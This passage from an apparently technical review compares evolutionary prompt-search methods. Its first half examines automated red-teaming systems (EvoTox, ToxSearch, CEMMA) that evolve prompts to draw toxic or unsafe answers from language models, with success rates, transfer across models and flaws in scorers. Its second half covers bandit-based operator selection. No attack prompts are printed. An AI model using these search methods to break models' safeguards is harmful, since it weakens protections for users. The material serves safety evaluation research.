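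Another search, EvoTox, shows the proposer's influence more directly. In *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), each run tested five rewordings per generation for ten generations, and the researchers repeated every combination of target, proposer and method 100 times. More than 64% of the time, a run using a proposer without safety training found higher-scoring failures than a run in which the target wrote its own tests. The proposer's size made little difference.

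EvoTox also tested telling the proposer how earlier prompts had scored, which is the idea behind ToxSearch's most productive operator. This made no significant difference in any of the 11 pairings of target and proposer, and adding a longer history made results significantly worse in ten of them. These results conflict with the operator's high elite rate in ToxSearch, though the two papers show the proposer different information. ToxSearch gives it the ten best prompts in the whole population.

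In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the operators and target fixed and changed only the proposer. Their system, CEMMA, searches for prompts that make an image-and-text model give unsafe answers, then trains the model on those failures. The starting prompts succeeded 38.60% of the time on one test set and 39.29% on another. The table shows the highest success rate each proposer reached.

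| Test set | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78.60% | 75.86% | 66.67% | 63.79% | 62.71% |
| Second | 78.57% | 74.07% | 71.19% | 64.71% | 56.90% |

With 60 prompts in the population, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6 points, so proposers with similar rates may not differ. Still, the gap between the best and worst proposers is 16 points on one set and 22 on the other, which is large enough to reverse many comparisons of operators if each operator used a different proposer.

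Shi and colleagues also removed operators while keeping Qwen3-Max as the proposer. Mutation alone raised the success rate but soon levelled off. Adding crossover brought faster but less consistent gains, adding a differential operator brought steadier gains, and using all three gave the highest final rate. The group of starting prompts with the highest initial success rate kept a high rate with any set of operators, so the differences came mostly from the weaker groups.

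This ablation may be confounded. If the operators produce too few offspring, the program fills the remaining places in the population with starting prompts, which succeed less often. A larger set of operators could therefore raise the population's success rate simply by leaving fewer places to fill.

Training on the failures helped repair the model. On tests outside the training set, the success rate against Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 20.90% to 2.53% after training on evolved prompts, compared with 7.69% after training on a fixed set. These percentages appear to come from about 70 to 80 prompts, so the two kinds of training differ by only three or four failures.

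### Blind spots in the scorer

Perspective API defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. A polite answer that gives dangerous medical advice could therefore score close to zero. This score favors an operator that makes the target's tone harsher over one that leads to calm but harmful advice, even if the harmful advice is the worse failure.

A refusal can also score high, for example if the target repeats offensive words while declining to answer. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) reduce the scores of refusals by 15%, as in their species experiment. A refusal that scores 0.40 still keeps 0.34, so it could outrank a real but mild failure.

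Human ratings support the scorer's high toxicity scores. For EvoTox, 30 psychologists and psychotherapists rated answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Answers to the starting prompts averaged 1.6 and answers to evolved prompts 4.5. But the sample came from prompts that had already received high scores, so it cannot show how many harmful answers the scorer missed.

Which method does better can depend on whether the goal is to find questions that the target fails to refuse or to find toxic answers. AutoDAN, a genetic search that makes small edits such as synonym swaps, had the lowest refusal rate of all the methods tested alongside EvoTox, but the answers it elicited had significantly lower toxicity scores than EvoTox's.

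Even a breakdown by type of failure depends on the scorer. EvoTox asks for five kinds of toxic content and counts how often each produces the next parent. Racism and homophobia were the most common, with shares of up to about 32% and 30%, compared with 20% if all five were equally likely. EvoTox concludes that these are the models' most common weaknesses. But the counts would look the same if the scorer scored such content higher or if the proposer wrote more effective prompts for it.

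### Scores measured only once

Every operator in ToxSearch lowered the score on average, but not every operator necessarily made prompts worse. The target ran at temperature 0.7, so the same prompt could get a different answer and score each time, and the search scored each prompt only once. Prompts with lucky scores were more likely to become elite parents, and their offspring were unlikely to be equally lucky.

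Suppose ten prompts all have a true average score of 0.30, and single scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.38. An exact copy of that prompt would score 0.08 lower on average.

The baselines also differ between operators. The score change is measured from the parent for most mutations, from the parents' average for crossover, and from the highest score among the ten best prompts for conditioning on the best prompts. The −0.18 for that last operator is therefore not comparable with the −0.06 for word swaps. Using the same kind of baseline for all operators would make their changes comparable, and scoring parents and offspring several more times after the search would remove the effect of lucky scores.

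### Do the failures carry over to other models?

Shelar and Desell collected 437 different elite prompts from their runs and tried each once on six other models. The average toxicity score was 0.342 on the original target and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others, or 30% to 54% lower. They interpret this as weaker transfer between models.

Some of the fall would probably have appeared even if the prompts had been rerun on the original model. The 0.342 comes from the same scores that made the prompts elite, and when a prompt appeared more than once, the researchers kept its highest score. The scores on the other models were not selected this way. The comparison lacks a fresh run of all 437 prompts on the original target, which is needed to estimate how much of the fall comes from selection.

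Selection may explain a good part of the 30% fall but probably not most of the 54% one. Suppose usable offspring averaged 0.20 on the original target, and real differences between prompts accounted for half of the variation in single scores. The elite prompts would then average about 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.342 − 0.20) = 0.27 on a second run, a fall of 21%. If real differences accounted for 80% of the variation, the fall would be only 8%. With the same offspring average, luck could not explain the 54% drop to 0.158, because a second run should not fall below that average.

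The paper's statements about model families also conflict with its figures. Its introduction and conclusion say that transfer was strongest within the Llama family. The averages were 0.240 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.208 for Mistral 7B, and 0.189 for both Phi-3.5 Mini and Gemma 2 9B. The two Llama 3.2 models scored 0.193 and 0.158, so neither was in the top two. The abstract says that the small Llama models resisted most strongly, which is true only of the one that scored 0.158.

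Refusals might partly reconcile the two claims. Llama 3.2 3B refused or gave an invalid answer to 43.9% of the prompts, and the 1B version did so for 25.6%. The results list both Llama averages under the 1B name, but the later discussion implies that 0.158 belongs to the 3B model. If the 3B model's refusals and invalid answers scored zero, its other answers averaged 0.158/0.561, or about 0.28, which is higher than any other model's overall average. If they scored above zero, the average for its other answers would be lower. The prompts may therefore have worked fairly well within the family when the model gave a valid answer, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

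ToxSearch does not report transfer separately for each operator, so its results cannot show which edits find weaknesses that models share, but *PromptRobust* does report this. When prompts altered to mislead T5-large were given to ChatGPT, the two word-swap methods lowered the score by 18% and 11%, while the two character methods lowered it by 4% and 0%. From ChatGPT to T5-large, no method lowered the score by more than 5%. The standard deviations were usually larger than the averages, and some altered prompts improved the second model's results.

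GPT-4 appears robust in that benchmark for a similar reason. Its score fell by only 8% on average, but the altered prompts came from a search against ChatGPT, so the search did not target the edits that would hurt GPT-4 most.

Word swaps may transfer better because models rely on the same words. The swaps may also have damaged the instruction, since a prompt that no longer describes the task will mislead any model or person. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check that each altered prompt still describes the task before counting its transfer as a shared weakness.

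## How should a search divide its budget among operators?

Operators differ in what they can improve and which failures they find, so most searches use several and must divide the budget among them. A search can give each operator a fixed share, apply the operators in an order planned in advance, or adjust the shares during the run.

Suppose 20% of one operator's offspring improve on their parent, and 5% of another's do. Splitting 200 offspring evenly between the two operators yields 25 improvements on average, while producing all 200 with the better one yields 40. But the better operator is unknown at the start, and identifying it uses part of the budget.

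### Fixed mixes and planned orders

The simplest option is to give every operator the same share, as *Promptbreeder* does. This uses many calls on weak operators, but it helps when we don't know in advance which operators will suit a task. Lamarckian mutation, for example, was *Promptbreeder*'s least successful operator on one task and its most valuable on another.

A planned order uses each operator when it should help most. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PhaseEvo* (later renamed SEE), alternate between wide and narrow search in four phases:

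1. **Varied start.** The proposer creates the first prompts by Lamarckian mutation, or by paraphrasing prompts that people wrote.
2. **Feedback-driven revision.** This improves each prompt quickly but can leave it stuck.
3. **Combination.** Crossover, and an operator that reads a list of several prompts, mix material from different lines of descent to get prompts unstuck.
4. **Paraphrase.** Cheap rewording makes the final small improvements.

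*PhaseEvo* based the order of its phases partly on a pilot experiment that applied each of four operators 100 times, in series of five. Feedback-driven revision made over 34% of its improvements at the first of the five steps, while the combining operators improved prompts about equally often at every step. *PhaseEvo* therefore ends a revision or paraphrase phase after one round without progress, but ends a combining phase only after four.

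The planned order did slightly better than a random one. After six rounds from the same starting prompts, the population's average score was 0.5 to 2.2 points higher on four tasks. The best prompt's score was 1.6 and 1.7 points higher on two tasks and the same on the other two. The pilot had used these four tasks, so the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

On some tasks, the choice of parents mattered more than the planned order. For crossover, Cui and colleagues prefer pairs of prompts that fail on different examples. On two tasks, this raised the average score by 5.2 and 4.6 points compared with choosing parents by embedding similarity, while the planned order had gained only 2.1 and 0.5.

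*CUCo* (2026), which evolves code, has a simpler plan. It mostly requests full rewrites at a high temperature for a set share of the generations, then mostly small edits at a low temperature. This fits the pattern in bit strings, where large steps succeed more often on poor parents than on good ones. However, a plan based only on the generation number will switch to small edits even if the prompts are still poor.

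### Operator choice as a bandit problem

Learning the operators' shares during the run is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between testing slot machines with unknown payouts and using the one that seems best. Here the operators are the machines. *TIDE* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out two complications: payoffs are noisy, because the same instruction gives different offspring each time, and they change as the population improves.

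A bandit method needs a reward for each use of an operator, an estimate of each operator's average reward, and a rule for choosing the next operator. The rule in *TIDE*, called UCB (for upper confidence bound), picks the operator with the highest value of

average reward + C√(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of uses so far, n is the number of uses of this operator, and C controls how much the program explores. Suppose C is 0.1 and N is 100. An operator with an average reward of 0.10 over 60 uses gets 0.139, while one with an average of 0.05 over 10 uses gets 0.146. The program tries the second operator next, because its average is still uncertain.

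Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead. It keeps a probability distribution for each operator's success rate, draws one value from each, and uses the operator with the highest value. The value drawn for an operator with 2 successes in 10 trials will sometimes be high, but for one with 20 in 100 it will nearly always be close to 20%.

Averaging an operator's rewards over the whole run makes its estimated value slow to change. After 60 uses, the next reward moves the average by only 1/61 of the difference between that reward and the average. If an operator stops working halfway through a search, the program may keep choosing it for a long time.

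### EPOCH's rule, step by step

Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues (2026), in *EPOCH*, use an estimate that forgets. Their system evolves heuristics written as code, which are short programs for problems such as planning a delivery route. It has one crossover and four mutations. After each use of an operator, the reward is

R = 0.6g + 0.25b + 0.15v

Here g is the share of training problems on which an offspring beats every stored heuristic, b is the share of valid offspring that beat their best parent on average, and v is the share of offspring that are valid. Suppose an operator writes eight heuristics. Six run, two of those beat their best parent on average, and together the offspring beat every stored heuristic on 10% of the training problems. The reward is 0.06 + 0.083 + 0.113, or about 0.26.

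The operator's quality Q is a running estimate. After each use it becomes 0.7Q + 0.3R, where R is the reward from that use. For example, a reward of about 0.27 raises Q from 0.20 to about 0.22. A reward from ten uses ago has less than 3% of the influence of the latest one.

Crossover has a starting weight of 3 and each mutation has a starting weight of 1. Next, the program multiplies each operator's starting weight by a factor of exp(6 × (Q − the mean Q)), with the factor limited to between 0.5 and 2. A quality 0.1 above the mean gives a factor of 1.82, and 0.1 below gives 0.55. At 0.2 above, the limit reduces the factor from 3.32 to 2. Finally, the program gives each of the five operators a minimum probability of 0.05 and divides the remaining 0.75 among them in proportion to their adjusted weights.

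| Operator | Quality minus mean | Weight | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 0 | 3 | 36% |
| Best mutation | +0.1 | 1.82 | 24% |
| Two average mutations | 0 | 1 each | 15% each |
| Worst mutation | −0.1 | 0.55 | 11% |

The rule's limits keep each mutation's share between 8% and 35%, however good or bad its results. This makes the search somewhat less efficient if one operator is bad throughout, but it lets the program detect when a poor operator becomes useful. The minimum also keeps the search from dropping an operator it needs, since Brandenberger and colleagues proved that generation, mutation and crossover can all be necessary.

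### How the reward shapes the search

A bandit gives more of the budget to operators that earn more reward, so the split depends on how reward is defined. Suppose offspring from "Reword this prompt" beat their parents 30% of the time, by one point, and fill a new category of an archive 1% of the time. Offspring from "Rewrite for another category" beat their parents only 5% of the time, but by ten points, and fill a new category 20% of the time. The table shows the average reward per offspring under three definitions of reward.

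| Reward | "Reword this prompt" | "Rewrite for another category" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the offspring beats its parent | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Points gained over the parent, or 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 if the offspring fills a new category | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Rewarding operators for any improvement over the parent favours safe edits. Rewarding them for new categories favours wide edits. Rewarding the size of the gain also favours the wide edit here, but is noisier because it depends on rare large successes.

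*EPOCH* tests this effect with five runs of each version. It measures how far the final set of heuristics falls short of a reference value, using the best heuristic in the set for each problem.

| Operator choice | Route planning | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with the full reward | 6.79% | 0.64% |
| Bandit without the reward for new records | 7.07% | 0.77% |
| Uniform choice | 7.15% | 0.76% |

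Without the reward for new records, the bandit did about as well as uniform choice. The full reward helped, probably because it matched the goal of finding a set of heuristics that covers many problems. A search for one prompt that does well on average might need a different reward.

Rewarding operators for improving on the parent has other flaws. An operator that happens to receive weak parents will look good. When the score is noisy, a rewording that changes a few answers at random will score above its parent almost as often as below it, so the operator will earn rewards without making progress. Comparing offspring with the best prompt so far, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids the first flaw but makes rewards rarer.

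Some operators also help only later, as when a crossover gives the next mutation a better starting point. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) therefore judges a whole search strategy by its progress over a window of steps, and has a language model write a new strategy when progress stalls. Longer windows capture more of these delayed effects but give fewer measurements. For example, a 100-step run with ten-step windows gives only ten measurements.

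Invalid offspring need a reward value too. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026), which searches for mathematical formulas, gives them −0.5. That may be too harsh for prompts, because a refusal caught before testing wastes only one call to the proposer, while a valid but useless prompt may waste 50 calls to the target. Dividing an operator's total reward by the total number of calls it used would treat the two more fairly.

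### Does learned choice beat uniform choice on text?

The broadest test on prompts, *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025), found a modest gain from adding a step to *EvoPrompt*. After the usual crossover and mutation, Thompson sampling picks one of 11 prompt-design strategies, such as assigning an expert role or asking for step-by-step reasoning, or leaves the prompt alone. The reward is 1 if the result scores higher than all its parents on 50 examples, and 0 otherwise. The earlier crossover can earn this reward by itself, so a strategy is useful only if it succeeds more often than leaving the prompt alone.

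The table shows average accuracy on 27 reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B as the target, with three runs per task.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| *EvoPrompt* alone | 48.43% |
| Proposer chooses among the strategies | 52.87% |
| Uniform choice | 53.87% |
| Thompson sampling | 55.67% |

Thompson sampling gained 1.80 points over uniform choice. It did better on 18 tasks, worse on seven and the same on two, a split that would be unusual if the two methods were equally good. But adding the strategies and choosing among them uniformly had already gained 5.44 points, about three times as much, so having useful operators mattered more than dividing the budget well among them.

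Some of the gain may come from answer format. The scoring program looks for the words "the answer is", and *EvoPrompt* alone scored only 14.67% on a logic task with five options, where guessing should give 20%. Thompson sampling's largest lead over uniform choice, 12.5 points, was on this task.

The results for bandits are less favourable in *StraTune* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which improves instruction documents for AI agents. In each round, a language model sees recent failures and a record of how earlier revisions turned out, then chooses one of three strategies: revise the current version directly, refine a separate draft over several rounds, or write several versions and test them. The table compares ways of choosing among these strategies, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. ε-greedy usually picks the option with the best record and occasionally picks a random one.

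| How the program chooses | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the record | 92.12 | 65.88 | 47.49 | 56.43 |
| Language model without the record | 91.74 | 34.12 | 46.09 | 52.14 |
| At random | 91.10 | 63.98 | 46.58 | 52.50 |
| ε-greedy bandit | 91.94 | 55.45 | 46.09 | 49.64 |
| UCB bandit | 90.92 | 38.39 | 46.02 | 53.21 |
| Thompson sampling | 91.41 | 45.02 | 46.07 | 53.57 |

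The language model with the record beat random choice by 1.02, 1.90, 0.91 and 3.93 points. All three bandits did worse than random choice on mathematics and web pages. Each run accepted at most two revisions, so nearly every reward was zero and the bandits had almost nothing to learn from.

The number of trials probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. Ashizawa and colleagues made 500 choices per run, while the main *StraTune* run on mathematics had 22 rounds. A researcher needs about 30 trials of each operator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 42% and 12%, and about 350 of each if the rates are 12% and 6%. A bandit can benefit from weaker evidence, but it can learn very little from 22 rounds with two successes.

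Language models also seem to choose operators poorly when they have no record of results. In *StraTune*, the model without the record did worse than random choice on three of the four benchmarks. In the test by Ashizawa and colleagues, the proposer also did slightly worse when it chose strategies itself than when they were chosen uniformly, though it could apply several strategies at once when it chose them itself.

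The *StraTune* margins are uncertain too. The 1.90-point margin in mathematics amounts to four of 211 questions. When the researchers repeated the successful run's sequence of strategies with the training examples in a different order, the score fell from 65.88 to 51.66. They conclude that the sequence no longer suited the failures that arose, but ordinary variation between runs could also have caused the drop.

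*RIDER* (Dragomirov and Kulin, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose among nine operators. It counts rewards from the last five generations, gives older ones less weight, and makes 10% of choices at random. The share of offspring that entered the population ranged from 1.8% for Lamarckian mutation to 53.3% for writing a new prompt from scratch, a difference large enough for a bandit to learn from. On a question-answering task, one refinement operator received 46% of the uses by the fourth generation.

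*RIDER* beat the strongest of five other methods in all 11 comparisons, but none of those methods chose uniformly among *RIDER*'s operators, so its gain over uniform choice is unknown. The wins could come from other features, such as a majority vote among five final prompts. Two of the wins were perfect scores for writing code documentation. Such scores would require matching the reference text almost exactly, so better prompts may not explain them.

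The budgets may also have been unequal. *RIDER* tests 36 offspring on 30 examples in each of eight generations, which would take 8,640 calls, but the paper reports about 3,500. The evolutionary methods it was compared with had about 3,000.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would change only how the program chooses operators. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Use the same operators and starting prompts throughout.** Compare uniform choice, a fixed mix tuned on other tasks, a planned order and a learned mix. Also take the average shares from the learned runs and use them as a fixed mix in new runs. If this does just as well, changing the shares over time added nothing.
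2. **Give every method the same total cost.** Count invalid offspring, calls to the proposer, tests on the target and any pilot runs. *StraTune* gives all methods the same number of runs of the target but leaves out the proposer, which used between 1.1% and 22.7% as many tokens as the target.
3. **Score prompts more than once.** Retest parents and offspring on new examples before crediting an operator. Choose the final prompt on one set of examples and confirm it on another, as *StraTune* does with a 60/40 split.
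4. **Repeat with several random seeds.** Use the same seeds for every method, and report the spread of results as well as the average.
5. **Repeat with several proposers.** An operator's yield can depend on whether the proposer will carry it out, as the refusals in ToxSearch showed.

Repeated runs are likely to use the most compute. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% probability takes about 35 runs of each method on a single task. Spreading the runs over many tasks is usually better, because it also shows whether the result depends on the task.
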